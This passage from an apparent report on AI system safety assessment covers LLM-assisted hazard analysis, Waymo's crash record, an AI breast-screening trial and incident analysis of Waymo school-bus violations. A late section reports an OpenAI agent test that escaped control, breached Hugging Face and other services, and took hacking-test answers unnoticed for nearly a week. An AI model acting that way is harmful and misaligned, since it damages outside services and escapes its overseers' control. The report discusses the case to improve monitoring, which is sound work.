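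Another common criticism of hazard analysis is that it produces long lists in which trivial and deadly items look alike. Thomas and Young agree that "long spreadsheets are not enough" and advise analysts to present the most important findings to the people who can act on them. This helps managers, but someone still has to decide which findings are most important. Language models make that harder, because writing 1,000 entries now takes much less work than judging them.

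*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested how well ChatGPT and Gemini could carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept better to the requested format, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or built properly on its earlier answers. These were versions from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better.

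Tetteh and colleagues gave language models more structure, using software that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on emergency brakes, a drug infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions produced per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 in between.

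Repeating the analysis with different random seeds usually changed a model's count only a little, though counts could differ fourfold between models. Nobody checked the entries against a list of real hazards, so Claude's 138 additional entries could include important discoveries, repeats, or both.

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the software itself, since a faulty hazard analysis can lead to an unsafe design. They identified hazards such as a model citing a safety standard that does not exist, or someone emailing a report that still contains known errors. From these hazards they derived eight rules for running the software. For example, it must log every call to a model, and it must block the PDF version of a report until its errors are fixed or an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

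The researchers then asked models to analyse the software and checked whether the results covered the eight rules. Claude Sonnet 4 and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and its smaller version covered three. However, the check relied on particular words and phrases, which a model can use without understanding the problem. In an earlier trial, coverage seemed to jump when the models received the full set of instructions, but the researchers reported that the jump disappeared when they repeated the trial under more controlled conditions.

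A separate test of the software's behaviour used 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations and overconfident conclusions. The average safety score was 1.03 out of 2 without special instructions and 1.85 with 21 rules about how to conduct the analysis. This is good evidence that the rules reduce known kinds of mistake, but it does not show whether the software finds the hazards that matter.

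### Probabilities and when to stop

Critics also object that STPA gives no probabilities. Nuclear regulators ask three questions about risk: what can go wrong, what the consequences would be, and how likely it is. Thomas's 2021 report presents STPA mainly as a way to identify what can go wrong and connect it to the consequences, though STPA's findings can also inform estimates of likelihood. NRC staff saw STPA as a complement to probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers calculate how often accidents will happen. For example, STPA might show that one maintenance error could disable two pumps, so their failures are not independent. The engineers would still need data on how often the error occurs.

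Another objection is that analysts have no clear point at which to stop. Testers can calculate in advance how many clean trials they need, but STPA has no such formula. It does have some natural limits. If a control structure has ten controllers with five commands each, there are 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 combinations of command and type to consider. Thomas and colleagues also divide the causes of an unsafe outcome into four classes. If the taxi fails to brake for a cyclist, for example, one of the following must be true:

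- The software received correct information about the cyclist but gave no command to brake.
- The information it received was missing or wrong.
- It gave the command, but the brakes did not receive it.
- The brakes received the command but did not respond.

These classes let a reviewer check that the analysts have considered every part of the control loop. But each class can contain any number of specific causes, and Thomas and colleagues warn that their examples are not a checklist. A team can therefore know it has finished the procedure without knowing whether it has found all the hazards. It might stop when further sessions produce little new, but that may only mean its members have run out of ideas.

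### Scoring hazard analysis against testing

These studies compare hazard analysis methods with each other or with the work of earlier designers. None of them scores both hazard analysis and statistical testing on the same AI system. The drone study by Senczyszyn and colleagues used hazard analysis and test flights together, but did not measure what each would have achieved alone. Only four of the 31 papers surveyed by Qi and colleagues turned STPA results into test cases.

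A better study could follow the model of NRC-supported research in a related field, human reliability analysis, which predicts how people will perform and where they will make mistakes. Researchers used different methods to predict how control-room crews would handle simulated accidents, then compared the predictions with what real crews did in a power station's simulator.

A taxi company could do something similar. One team would test the cars and predict how often certain events will happen. Another team, with the same budget, would analyse the service and list the ways it could endanger someone. The company would keep both sets of predictions sealed while the cars, remote staff and mechanics worked through several months of simulated operation. Judges who did not know which team made each prediction would then check how many of the dangerous events each team had foreseen, how accurate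 the predicted frequencies were, and how many of the dangers they warned of never occurred.

The trial would have to take place in a simulator, because the company could not ethically withhold a warning while its cars carried passengers. Engineers would also have to leave the predicted hazards unfixed until the end, because fixing them would prevent the predicted failures and make correct predictions look wrong.

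## Statistical evidence from whole systems in use

The strongest statistical evidence about safety comes from counting what happens to people while a complete system is in use, because the count includes the effects of every part, whether or not anyone has analysed them. Waymo's crash record and a Swedish trial of breast screening are two large examples.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

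| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |

The counts come from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals are calculated as if the human figure were exact. If three serious crashes happened, the long-run average for that distance could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8, which is 1% to 15% of 58. A larger human sample would barely narrow these intervals, because nearly all the chance variation comes from Waymo's small counts. But the intervals do not allow for a mistake in the human benchmark, which is a bigger worry than chance.

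Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis operate, excluding freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the right one to compare with a taxi fleet's, because the fleet usually supplies only one of the vehicles in a crash.

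In the third step, the researchers raise the number of human injury crashes, because the US government estimates that police never hear about 32% of them. They do not raise the numbers for airbags or serious injuries, for lack of a good estimate. Finally, they weight each part of a city by how much the taxis drive there:

benchmark = Σ *w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in area *i* and *r*ᵢ is the human crash rate there. This matters because the taxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where people crash more often.

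The third and fourth steps both raise the number of crashes expected of human drivers, which favors Waymo in the comparison. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo would have 74% fewer. The weighting has its largest effect in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers. In the other four areas together, Waymo had about 73% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes either way, though the exact percentage depends on the method.

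The result has also been fairly stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier peer-reviewed comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, who used the same general approach. At 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes. At 56.7 million, they had enough data to separate 11 crash types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at both 170 million and 220 million miles. The reduction in serious crashes went from 92% to 94% and then 95%, but there were too few serious crashes for this to be evidence of improvement.

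Anyone can repeat most of the calculation, because Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash in the federal records, though the mileage is self-reported.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with the crash reports that driverless car companies had to send to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. The 1,692 records contained many duplicates and described 977 incidents. The researchers removed incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, such as driving over small debris. They also removed two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

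Most of the 736 reported incidents were too minor to compare with police records. A driverless car company had to report almost any contact, while a person who scrapes a bumper usually doesn't report it. The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymos with no driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

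The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers judged serious enough to count. If they had counted only the definite cases, Waymo would have had 25 crashes and a rate 88% below the human one. If they had counted all 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos, the rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure. For Waymo's true rate to match the human one, they would have to have wrongly excluded about 140 incidents as too minor. That seems unlikely, since they included every "maybe" in Waymo's total.

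Austin was the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, at 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48, or about 3% higher. Waymo's rate is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, and its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 13. With one fewer crash, the rate would have been 48% lower than the human one. These data are therefore too limited to show whether Waymo was better or worse than people in Austin. By June 2026, the company had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. This result is much better supported, but it concerns a different outcome.

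In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds and about 75% fewer with injuries, while Waymo reports 90% fewer with injuries. The difference comes largely from the benchmarks for human drivers. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and its surroundings, and has 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and much of the rest probably comes from its focus on the city's busiest streets. Waymo's approach is better suited to estimating what would have happened if people had driven the same trips, but the IIHS approach requires fewer assumptions. The true reduction in injury crashes could reasonably lie between the two estimates.

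Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human drivers in both benchmarks include drunk and distracted people, so the results do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver, or that its taxis are as safe as they could be. Older cars also make the human figures worse, but perhaps not by much. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims in which its rate of injury claims was 92% lower than that of all vehicles and 90% lower than that of recent models.

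Empty taxis also complicate the comparison, because a crash with fewer people in it is less likely to injure someone. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside. About 19% of the crashes with empty Waymos caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 45% of those with occupied ones. If all 64 had carried passengers and 45% of the crashes had injured someone, there would have been 29 injury crashes instead of 21. Applying the same increase to Waymo's latest figures would reduce its advantage from 82% to about 75%, so empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

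The federal crash reports are a poor basis for routine monitoring. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for any operator except Waymo. Some companies also redact the description of what happened. In China, the operator Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Waymo's good record is not evidence about the safety of these other operators.

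### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's total mileage is now about the same, and at about four million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July 2026. However, those miles do not meet the criterion, because people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars.

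News reports describe at least three such crashes up to early December 2026:

- In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban, reporting for NBC Bay Area, described it as the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo. Boing Boing (2025) relays the company's account that the taxi was giving way to a pedestrian, and that another vehicle hit the rider less than a second later and drove off.
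- In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, according to Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*.

A fourth is possible, because a crash on 16 November involving two Waymos reportedly left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

With three deaths, the same kind of calculation would require about 710 million miles instead of 275 million for a comparison with the 2013 national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads. The IIHS data are a closer comparison. On ordinary roads in the four urban areas it studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes in its 271 million miles. Two of its known fatal crashes, in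 San Francisco and Tempe, occurred within those miles.

Two fatal crashes instead of the expected six is encouraging, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 20% more. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small to show a significant difference.

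The Waymo is not blamed in any of these accounts of the three deaths. If Waymo's cars have caused no deaths, the data for June 2026 rule out a rate above about 1.1 per 100 million miles. This limit is not directly comparable with the human figure of 2.2, which includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. A fair comparison would require assigning blame in thousands of human crashes by the same rules.

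The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since many of the same crashes could cause either. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and run its software in a simulation of each. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars avoid many of the mistakes that lead human drivers into fatal crashes. The simulations cannot reveal deaths from mistakes that only a driverless car would make, because human crashes don't include those mistakes.

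### A randomised trial of breast screening

Waymo's analysts have to adjust for differences between its trips and those of human drivers. Researchers who run a randomised trial avoid most of that work by assigning the new system at random.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or a new one. In the new procedure, software estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests.

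The researchers counted the cancers found at screening and the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed between a clear result and the next scheduled screening. Radiologists miss some interval cancers at screening, and others grow quickly afterwards.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | about 53,000 | about 53,000 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
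| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The new procedure did not cause more false alarms, and an earlier report from the trial found that it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The hospitals wanted to know what would happen to women if they changed the procedure, which included removing the second radiologist from most cases. An accuracy test of the software on stored mammograms could not have answered this, because the effect depends on whether the remaining radiologist trusts the software too much, overlooks cancers it has not marked, or calls back too many women because of its marks. The experiment with silent prescribing alerts showed that people can do worse when a usually reliable system gives no warning. The trial's results include all these effects, so the researchers did not have to measure any of them separately.

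Randomisation also tends to balance differences that nobody has recorded. Women with a family history of cancer, dense breast tissue or a habit of missing appointments should be about equally common in both groups. Any difference in the groups' results is then due to the procedure or chance.

There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the fall could plausibly be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial mainly to show that the new procedure was not much worse, and decided in advance to accept an increase of no more than 20%. The upper limit of 18% meets that standard. The result supports the claim that hospitals can save radiologists a lot of time without missing many more cancers, but it does not establish that they will miss fewer.

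The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards, so it had 65 more in total. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have nearly the same number of cancers, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Most of the extra cancers were probably ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or that would never have caused harm. Early detection may save lives in the first case but leads to needless treatment in the second. Later screenings should help to distinguish the two, because if the AI group's cancers were simply found sooner, fewer should be found in that group next time.

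The trial was large and careful, but it tested one AI product in one country. Results might differ at a hospital with less experienced radiologists or with a later version of the software.

### Harm comes before the evidence

Collecting outcome statistics means putting the system into use and waiting for people to be hurt. Waymo's injury rate is known fairly precisely because its cars were in 183 injury crashes. Human drivers would have had far more, so putting the cars into use was probably worthwhile, but nobody could have known this from crash data before the first driverless trip. Waymo says it uses crash statistics as a check after the event, and decides whether a new version is safe enough to release by other means, including hazard analysis and tests. Waiting for outcomes would be unacceptable for a system whose worst failure could kill thousands of people at once.

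The Swedish researchers reduced this problem by keeping radiologists in charge and following a fixed plan. A taxi company could borrow part of their method by installing each update in a random half of its cars, so that both halves share the same streets, weather and remote staff. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes and each half drove two million miles a week, the company would need about 18 weeks for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. By then it might have replaced both versions. It could detect a similar increase in more common events, such as hard braking, much sooner.

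### Averages over a changing system

Waymo's figures combine all the versions of its software since it began carrying passengers without a driver. The company explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that researchers commonly pool data in studies of other safety technology. Pooling is reasonable for estimating whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but less useful for assessing the current version.

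Cumulative totals can hide a recent change in safety. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled after March 2026, its total for all miles up to June would still have shown 79% fewer crashes than the benchmark, instead of 82%. Subtracting the earlier counts from the later ones could reveal the change, but serious crashes are too rare for this to work. At the current average, one happens about every 90 million miles, or every five months. If an update made them twice as common, the increase could take years to detect.

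Averages also hide differences between places and situations. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. The data include no snow, because the five areas get almost none. The reduction in injury crashes is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers.

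When a Waymo is in a rear-end crash, it is usually the car in front. In the IIHS study, Waymos ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance. Understanding AI reviewed reports on 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of these happened while the Waymo was at a stop sign or traffic light, where it had little choice but to wait. In a few, it may have braked for something that wasn't there.

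The crash rate showed that rear-end collisions deserved attention, but to separate these cases, someone had to read the reports and find out what the taxis were doing.

### Harm outside the count

Understanding AI also describes a crash in October 2025 that Waymo's comparison leaves out. A routing error sent a taxi that was not approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. The taxi stopped in the right lane, just past the entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV driver trying to get around the taxi hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain.

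Waymo counts only crashes in which its vehicle was hit or hit something, which excludes any crash its vehicle caused without being touched. Police records don't list untouched vehicles either, so including them for Waymo alone would make the comparison with human drivers unfair. But excluding them is fair only if human drivers cause such crashes about as often. A driverless car may cause more of them if it stops wherever it reaches the limits of its software.

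Some harm does not involve a crash. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. If such a delay caused a death, comparisons of crash rates would not include it. They would also leave out the times Waymos drove past stopped school buses in Austin. The NTSB recorded of one such incident that "A crash did not occur."

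A company can also count how often its cars block ambulances or pass stopped school buses, but these events do not set off an airbag or produce an insurance claim. Someone has to work out how to recognise them in the cars' logs and give firefighters and bus drivers a way to report the ones the cars fail to detect.

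## What incident investigations show

Investigators can study a dangerous event even if nobody was hurt. They work back from what the car did to the people and software that allowed it. Two federal agencies are doing this for the school bus incidents in Austin.

### The school buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Georgia has a similar law. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. A news report about this led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation in October. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet had probably done the same thing before, because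 it covered about two million miles a week.

The Austin school district, which had cameras on all 519 of its buses, then checked its own recordings. By 20 November it had found 19 illegal passes by Waymos since classes began in August. Its bus drivers had not reported any Waymos, a district police chief says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

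By then Waymo's engineers had identified a cause, which the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

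Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, reports five school bus violations after 5 November, when Waymo had told them that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the correction yet, but that cannot explain the violations in December and January. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests in early December, and that two or three more violations followed. The total had reached 24 by mid-January.

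The blocked-bus explanation may never have accounted for all of the incidents. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman writes that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years and is a severe critic of Waymo, but anyone can check this claim against the videos.

The incident of 12 January 2026 involved a remote worker. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a clear morning, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus, and the Waymo sent a remote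 assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, followed by another car. Nobody was hit.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was fully installed.

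### Who controlled the car

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the companion to STPA for events that have already happened. Analysts gather the basic facts, draw the control structure, examine what each controller did and why, look for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommend changes. The published facts about 12 January are enough for a rough version of this analysis.

| Controller | What it could do | What it knew | What was missing |
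|---|---|---|---|
| The car's software | Wait or drive on | Its sensor data and the agent's answer | A rule to wait until the signals were off, whatever the agent said |
| Remote agent | Answer the car's question | Not published | A second check on a "No" |
| Waymo's managers | Set the rules for cars and agents, or suspend service | Their own monitoring, traffic citations, the district's letters | A published limit on violations beyond which service stops |
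| School district | Ask Waymo to stop | Video from its buses | Authority over the cars |
| NHTSA | Demand information and press for a recall | Reports from Waymo, the district and the news | Early proof that the correction worked |

The NTSB has not published what the agent saw, so several explanations are possible. The flashing lights may have been dark in the image, or passing vehicles may have hidden the stop arms. The agent may have misunderstood "active signals", or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was only parked. Each would need a different remedy, such as live video instead of a still picture, or a clearer question.

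*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on remote assistance at seven companies, raises two other possibilities, both of which seem unlikely. One is that the agent had no American driving licence, but the Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The other is that a slow connection made the picture out of date, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and the bus stood still while four vehicles drove past it.

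The senator's staff also ask why the car followed bad advice, which is a better question. Waymo had told them that its cars can reject an agent's suggestions, and it insists that agents advise the cars but don't control them. Whether an answer is advice or a command depends on how the car responds to it, just as the hospital's sepsis alert became a command when doctors had to obey it. On 12 January the car was waiting safely until it received the answer.

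A suitable safety constraint would be that a car must not pass a stopped school bus until it has positive evidence that the signals are off, and that one agent's "No" is not enough. A wrong "No" can send the car towards a child, which is far worse than the few minutes' delay caused by a wrong "Yes". Waymo could enforce the constraint by asking a second agent, or by making the car wait until the bus folds its stop arms or drives away.

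This would sometimes leave a taxi waiting opposite a parked bus with nobody on board, the kind of obstruction that the feature behind the recall was meant to prevent. The designers therefore have to decide which constraint takes priority. Waymo's correction made the car's software prioritize staying still for a bus over getting out of the way. That does not help if the software has just accepted an agent's report that the bus isn't signalling.

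The district asked Waymo to keep all its cars off the road for about four hours every school morning and afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. Koopman suggests narrower limits, such as avoiding bus stops at their scheduled times, which school districts publish. Both approaches reduce the danger whether the cause is the prediction software, a remote agent or something nobody has found yet. They also reduce the service, and Waymo would argue that some of its passengers would then travel with more dangerous human drivers.

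### Could anyone have found the problem earlier?

An STPA that included the remote staff would very probably have listed "the agent reports that the signals are off when they are on", because analysts ask when each answer an agent can give would be dangerous. They would have been less likely to choose the right constraint. They might have decided that agents would rarely make such an obvious mistake, or that the car's own sensors would catch it.

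The prediction error would have been harder to find. Analysts could have noticed that a rule against blocking buses might conflict with a rule to stop for them. But the older feature had caused no known problems until the new release changed the predictions, so the team would have had to revisit the conflict before that release.

Waymo's hazard analysts may have missed these hazards, or they may have listed them and relied on safeguards that did not work. The company has not published the analysis, so the case is not evidence that hazard analysis would have prevented the violations. The missing constraint will also seem obvious to anyone who has read about the agent's "No", but in an analysis done beforehand it might have been one line among several hundred.

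Enough targeted tests could have found the prediction error. If a taxi wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, testers would have an 82% chance of seeing no violation in 200 staged encounters, so a good result would mean little. A simulator could supply the roughly 3,000 encounters needed before each release, with different road layouts and with traffic waiting behind the taxi. Testers could also look for the conditions in which the software calculates that the taxi is blocking the bus, which should produce failures much faster.

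A test of the car alone would probably have rated its behavior on 12 January as correct, because it stopped before any other vehicle did and sent remote staff a query about the signals. To find the weakness, testers would have had to include the remote staff, for example by showing them several thousand recordings of buses stopping, at realistic speed, and counting their wrong answers.

Crash statistics did not reveal the problem because the cars hit nobody. The 24 uneventful passes are also weak evidence about collisions, because by the formula for failure-free testing they rule out only a collision risk above about 12% per pass. Waymo's stronger argument, made in the recall report, is that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working as the cars went by. According to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school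 buses*, the company also said its cars had proceeded cautiously when no one was present, but the district's letter describes a recording in which a student was still in the road.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that the company's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, and that he was confident they do better than human drivers. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes this statement alongside an estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Human drivers are certainly a low standard for comparison. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers.

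Koopman's rough calculation instead suggests that Waymo has a higher violation rate than human drivers. Austin's cameras had caught more than 7,000 violations, which he treats as about 1% of human drivers. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars, or 12%. But NHTSA's figures for October 2025 imply that each Waymo drives about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as far as a typical private car. Adjusting for mileage reduces the difference from twelvefold to about threefold, and it could still shrink or grow depending on how often each group drives past schools at bus time.

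Koopman's other comparison is harder for Waymo to answer. About 98% of people ticketed in the first school term did not receive a second ticket, while Waymo's cars kept committing the offence after two announced corrections. A fleet of 200 cars has more chances to reoffend than one motorist, but the cars all run the same software, so a correction that works should stop the violation in all of them.

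The right measure is the share of encounters with a stopped, signalling school bus in which the driver passes illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Publicly, Waymo has given only a nationwide figure of "thousands" a week. Researchers could estimate the share for human drivers from Austin's bus cameras by counting the drivers who stopped as well as those who didn't. Until the shares for both Waymo and human drivers are known, neither Peña's claim nor Koopman's is well supported.

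Waymo may have improved since. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

### Too many cars asking at once

Remote assistance also played a part when Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic signals during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. This worked for the first few hours. Around 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal, the answers slowed, and the cars waited in the road.

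The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time. If each agent could answer two requests a minute, together they could answer 140. At 120 requests a minute, cars would get an answer quickly. At 170, the queue would grow by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and a car making a new request would wait more than two minutes for an answer.

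Pimentel and Guska (2026) analysed this kind of event in *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, for a workshop at MIT in March 2026. They counted congestion and blocked emergency crews as losses, as well as crashes. In their control structure, a fleet operator directs remote operators, who direct the cars over a wireless network. The fleet can observe traffic lights, pedestrians and other drivers but cannot control them. The loss scenarios include a power cut, a network failure, slow communication and overloaded remote operators.

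The analysis also lists wrong advice from a remote operator, such as saying a red light is green. This closely resembles the school bus incident, but Pimentel and Guska presented the analysis three weeks after the NTSB published its account, so it does not count as a prediction.

Their most useful requirement is that cars have fallback rules for when an expected answer does not arrive. They leave the rules themselves for later, and several of their constraints require only "acceptable" delays and reliability, which engineers cannot test until someone sets a number. The same fallback would not suit every situation. At a dark traffic signal, a good fallback may be to take turns with other traffic and cross, but a car that is unsure about a school bus should stay where it is.

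### A breach that its owner did not notice

In July 2026, an OpenAI test got out of control and breached Hugging Face, and OpenAI lacked feedback about its own test. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent had also breached several other services.

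OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time but apparently did not know it needed to. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but had no control over the agent. The Austin school district similarly had videos of the violations but no authority over the cars, though unlike Hugging Face, it knew whose they were.

The missing information had to come from the system around the model, because a benchmark score would not have provided it. The stolen data reportedly included answers to a test of hacking skills, so the theft could even have made the agent look more capable. One suitable constraint is that nobody may run such a test unless a person on duty can see what the agent contacts outside the test environment and can shut it down. Another is that outsiders must have a quick way to report suspicious activity to someone with that authority.

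A control diagram would make it easy to notice if nobody was receiving this information. It would help less if OpenAI had monitoring that failed or alarms that nobody read. The press accounts do not establish which of these happened, and investigators would need the company's internal records to find out.

Porcaro, a law professor, proposes making companies pay for such damage even if they were careful, as American courts do for blasting with dynamite. This would be another form of control in Leveson's broad sense, because it would give companies a financial reason to detect a breach early. It might also give them a reason to keep quiet about a breach that nobody else has traced to them.

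### Lessons from 100 incidents

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) looks for patterns in 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The two Software Engineering Institute researchers found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were deaths, injuries and property damage, often because a vehicle or other machine came too close to something. People also lost their freedom, income or benefits, often because a system wrongly imposed a penalty or withheld help.

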